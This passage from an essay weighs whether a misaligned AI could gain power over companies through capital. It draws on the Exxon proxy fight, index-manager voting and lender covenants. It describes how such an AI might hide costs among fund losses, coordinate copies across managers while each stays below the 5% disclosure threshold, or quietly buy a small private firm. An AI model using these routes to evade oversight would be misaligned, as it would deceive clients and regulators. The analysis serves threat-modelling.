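| Kaisa Hietala | BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street | 1,511 million | Yes |
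| Gregory Goff | BlackRock, Vanguard | 1,426 million | Yes |
| Alexander Karsner | BlackRock, State Street | 1,218 million | Yes |
| Anders Runevad | None | 295 million | No |

Karsner beat the closest losing candidate by 73 million votes, or 1.7% of the shares. Engine No. 1 itself held roughly 850,000 shares, about 1% of that margin. BlackRock had 283 million shares, so Karsner would have lost without its votes. Large pension funds backed Runevad too, but he still lost by a wide margin.

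Winning the seats brought limited control over Exxon's decisions. In May 2024, Exxon completed its $60 billion purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, which more than doubled its production in Texas's largest oil region, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2024). In December 2025, it cut its planned low-carbon spending from $30 billion to $20 billion, blaming weak demand and less supportive governments, according to Semafor's *Exxon plans to cut low-carbon spending by a third* (2025). The lower figure is still well above the $3 billion over five years that Exxon had planned for hydrogen and carbon capture before the vote. But the two plans may cover different kinds of spending, and nobody knows what the old board would have done.

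A persuasive AI could influence a huge company with a stake worth a few tens of millions of dollars. Its power would then come from persuading other investors, so managing billions would add little. It would also have to make its argument in public, where those investors can ask who is behind it.

### The power of the largest index managers

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street held about 21% of Exxon's shares, which came to nearly 30% of the votes because many other shareholders didn't vote. Across the S&P 500 they cast about a quarter of all votes, according to Harvard Magazine's *Passive Corporate Governance*. In *The Specter of the Giant Three*, Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) expect the three firms' share to keep growing, and SWFI's *Do the Index Giants Have Too Much Control Over Corporate Voting?* reports the projection as 41% within 20 years. Such a projection assumes that savers keep moving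 into index funds at a similar rate and that no law stops the growth.

Bebchuk and Hirst (2022), in *Big Three Power, and Why It Matters*, worry mostly that the managers do too little with these votes. They argue that the three spend too little on overseeing companies and defer too much to executives. This may be because the managers receive so little of any gain. Suppose an index manager has 7% of a $100 billion company and charges its clients 0.05% a year. If it persuades the company to make a change that adds $100 million to the company's value, the clients gain $7 million, but the manager's fees rise by only $3,500 a year, which is less than the cost of meeting with the company.

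AI could make the analysis almost free, as J.P. Morgan's Proxy IQ is meant to do for the bank's own voting. The managers might then use power they already have, and the person or AI that wrote the analysis would have some influence over how they use it.

A large shareholder might affect companies without asking for anything. In 2018 the economists José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu reported that air fares in the United States rose by roughly 3% to 7% on routes where the same investors owned more of the competing airlines. An investor who owns two rivals gains little when one takes customers from the other by cutting prices, so executives who want to please their shareholders may compete less hard.

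Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone reanalysed the airline data and concluded that the link came from the airlines' market shares, which are part of the measure of common ownership, and not from who owned the airlines. Critics also question how an index manager's interests would reach the staff who set fares. The question remains open, but even if Azar and his colleagues are right, common ownership only pushes companies in one general direction and wouldn't let an AI choose a goal for them.

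### Board seats, loans and refusing to invest

Investors in private companies can often give orders more directly. A buyout fund that owns a company can replace its chief executive, and a venture investor often gets a seat on the board. A lender has no vote but can write conditions into the loan. Suppose a company borrows $50 million and promises to keep its debt below four times its yearly profit. If profit drops from $15 million to $10 million, the ratio rises from 3.3 to 5 and the lender can demand its money back. The lender may agree to wait if the company sells a division or hires a different finance chief. Lenders therefore have the most power over companies already in trouble.

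Berk and van Binsbergen point out that refusing to invest in a profitable project usually won't stop it, because other investors will fund it. They expect an investor to have more effect by funding projects that nobody else would. For example, an investor who funds a project that costs $100 million and is worth only $90 million loses $10 million, but creates $100 million of activity that otherwise wouldn't have happened.

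Managing a fund may be the easiest way for a misaligned AI to use other people's money. If it managed $10 billion, a $10 million loss would be 0.1% of the fund, far too small to notice among ordinary gains and losses. At Two Sigma, altered models cost some clients $165 million and went unnoticed for 21 months. Private investors, however, make few deals and usually discuss each one in a committee, so someone could ask why a project deserved $100 million.

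### The same $10 billion in large and small companies

How much influence $10 billion buys depends heavily on where it goes.

| | 500 companies worth $100bn each | 20 companies worth $5bn each |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in each company | $20m | $500m |
| Share of each company | 0.02% | 10% |
| Support needed from other shareholders to win a vote | 49.99% | 44.4% |
| Loss to the fund if one company fails | 0.2% | 5% |

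The spread-out fund owns 0.02% of each of 500 companies, the same share that Engine No. 1 owned of one. It would need to win over the other shareholders at each company. The concentrated fund could expect access to the chief executive, but it still wouldn't have control, because it would lose any vote in which most other shareholders firmly disagreed with it.

Concentration is expensive because large purchases raise share prices. If each dollar spent on a company's shares adds about a dollar to its value, buying 10% of the company raises the price by about 10%, and the fund pays about 5% more than the original price on average. Across 20 companies, the extra comes to $500 million, and selling the shares would similarly push prices down.

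A manager with $10 billion can have a large say in some fairly small companies or almost none in many big ones. Large index managers don't face this choice, since a manager with $5 trillion could own 10% of all 500 large companies. An AI would have to run a fund manager of that size, or many smaller funds together, before control of capital alone gave it much influence over the biggest firms.

### The checks on a manager, and what a shared model does to them

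Several safeguards limit an investment manager's influence over companies. Most were designed for misconduct by a single manager, and some work much less well if many managers rely on the same model.

| Check | What it does | If many managers use one model |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Sets what the fund may buy | Holds, if something other than the model checks the trades |
| Risk limits | Cap each position | Hold for each fund, but nobody caps the total |
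| Custodian | Keeps the assets safe and moves them only on proper instructions | Holds |
| Disclosure at 5% | Reveals large stakes | Can fail, if each manager stays below 5% |
| Redemptions | Let clients leave | Weaken, if the next manager uses the model too |
| Rival investors | Outvote the manager or fund companies it rejects | Weaken as more rivals use the model |

The limits on a single fund may be less restrictive than they appear. A rule against putting more than 5% of the fund in one company would allow the concentrated portfolio above, because $500 million is 5% of $10 billion. A rule against owning more than 5% of any company would cut each stake from 10% to 5%.

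A fund's custodian, the bank that holds its securities, would stop an AI from sending the shares to an account the AI controlled, whichever model the managers used. But the custodian doesn't check whether a purchase is sensible, so it offers no protection against an AI that buys permitted shares for a bad reason.

In the United States, an investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's shares must disclose it publicly, and must disclose more if it wants to influence who controls the company. Investors who act together count as one. But managers who rented the same model without any agreement among themselves probably wouldn't count as a group, so ten of them could each hold 4% without reaching the threshold.

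Clients keep their legal right to leave, but they mostly use it after poor returns. If an AI sacrificed 0.1% a year in returns to pursue its own aims, they would have no reason to leave. If they did leave and hired another manager that used the same model, the new manager might buy the same shares again.

Competition from other investors is probably the most important check, because it works even if nobody knows that something is wrong. If one lender turns down a good company for a strange reason, another can make money by lending to it. This check fails only if most other lenders would turn the company down for the same reason.

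### A deliberate attempt

All the evidence on exit, voice and control comes from human investors, so applying it to a misaligned AI takes some guesswork.

The strongest argument that a misaligned AI could gain real power is that it might need only one small company with a data centre or a laboratory, which a private fund can buy outright. If dozens of managers used copies of the same model, the copies could support the same directors without communicating, and each manager would see only a reasonable-looking recommendation. The AI could hide the cost of these decisions among normal losses, and clients in private funds couldn't withdraw their money for years even if they became suspicious.

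The strongest objection is that the AI would still depend on people at each of these steps. Clients own the money, a custodian holds the shares, and the directors the AI helps elect are people with their own opinions and legal duties to the company. Exxon's new directors, for example, didn't stop it from buying Pioneer. Other investors also have the money and the motive to bet against anyone who overpays for a company. A system able to coordinate dozens of funds in secret could probably get what it wanted more easily through persuasion or theft, without the trade records and audits that come with managing money.

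Control of capital seems less likely to give a misaligned AI power over large listed companies, where stakes are small and shareholder campaigns are public, than over small private ones, where a single deal can bring control and few outsiders are watching.

### Gradual drift

Gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over decisions because machines make them well, can happen without any AI seeking power or hiding anything. Several reasons to expect a deliberate attempt to fail therefore don't apply. There is no secret coordination for an audit to find, and clients won't withdraw their money because they are happy with the returns. A mandate doesn't help either if the trustees ask a model to draft it.

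Three managers already cast about a quarter of the votes at America's largest companies, and they have little financial reason to consider most of those votes carefully. If they let models prepare the votes and stopped checking them, then even without anyone buying shares, the models would gain a good deal of influence over these companies within a few voting seasons.

If a model gained power over firms through asset managers' votes, people could reverse this more easily than a takeover by a hostile system, at least while they still wanted to. Legislators can change who votes the shares. *Stewardship Theater* (2022), for example, argues that regulators should make asset managers ask their funds' investors for their views and reflect the answers in their votes. A model that took over an asset manager's voting would then have less power, unless the investors asked the same model how to answer.

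It is also unclear that AI would gain this power at first. A model trained on the index managers' past votes would learn to defer to executives, as Bebchuk and Hirst say the managers do. Chief executives would then be the first to benefit, because they would face even less opposition from their shareholders. Whether people stayed in charge of the companies would depend on how much of their own work those executives had delegated to AI.
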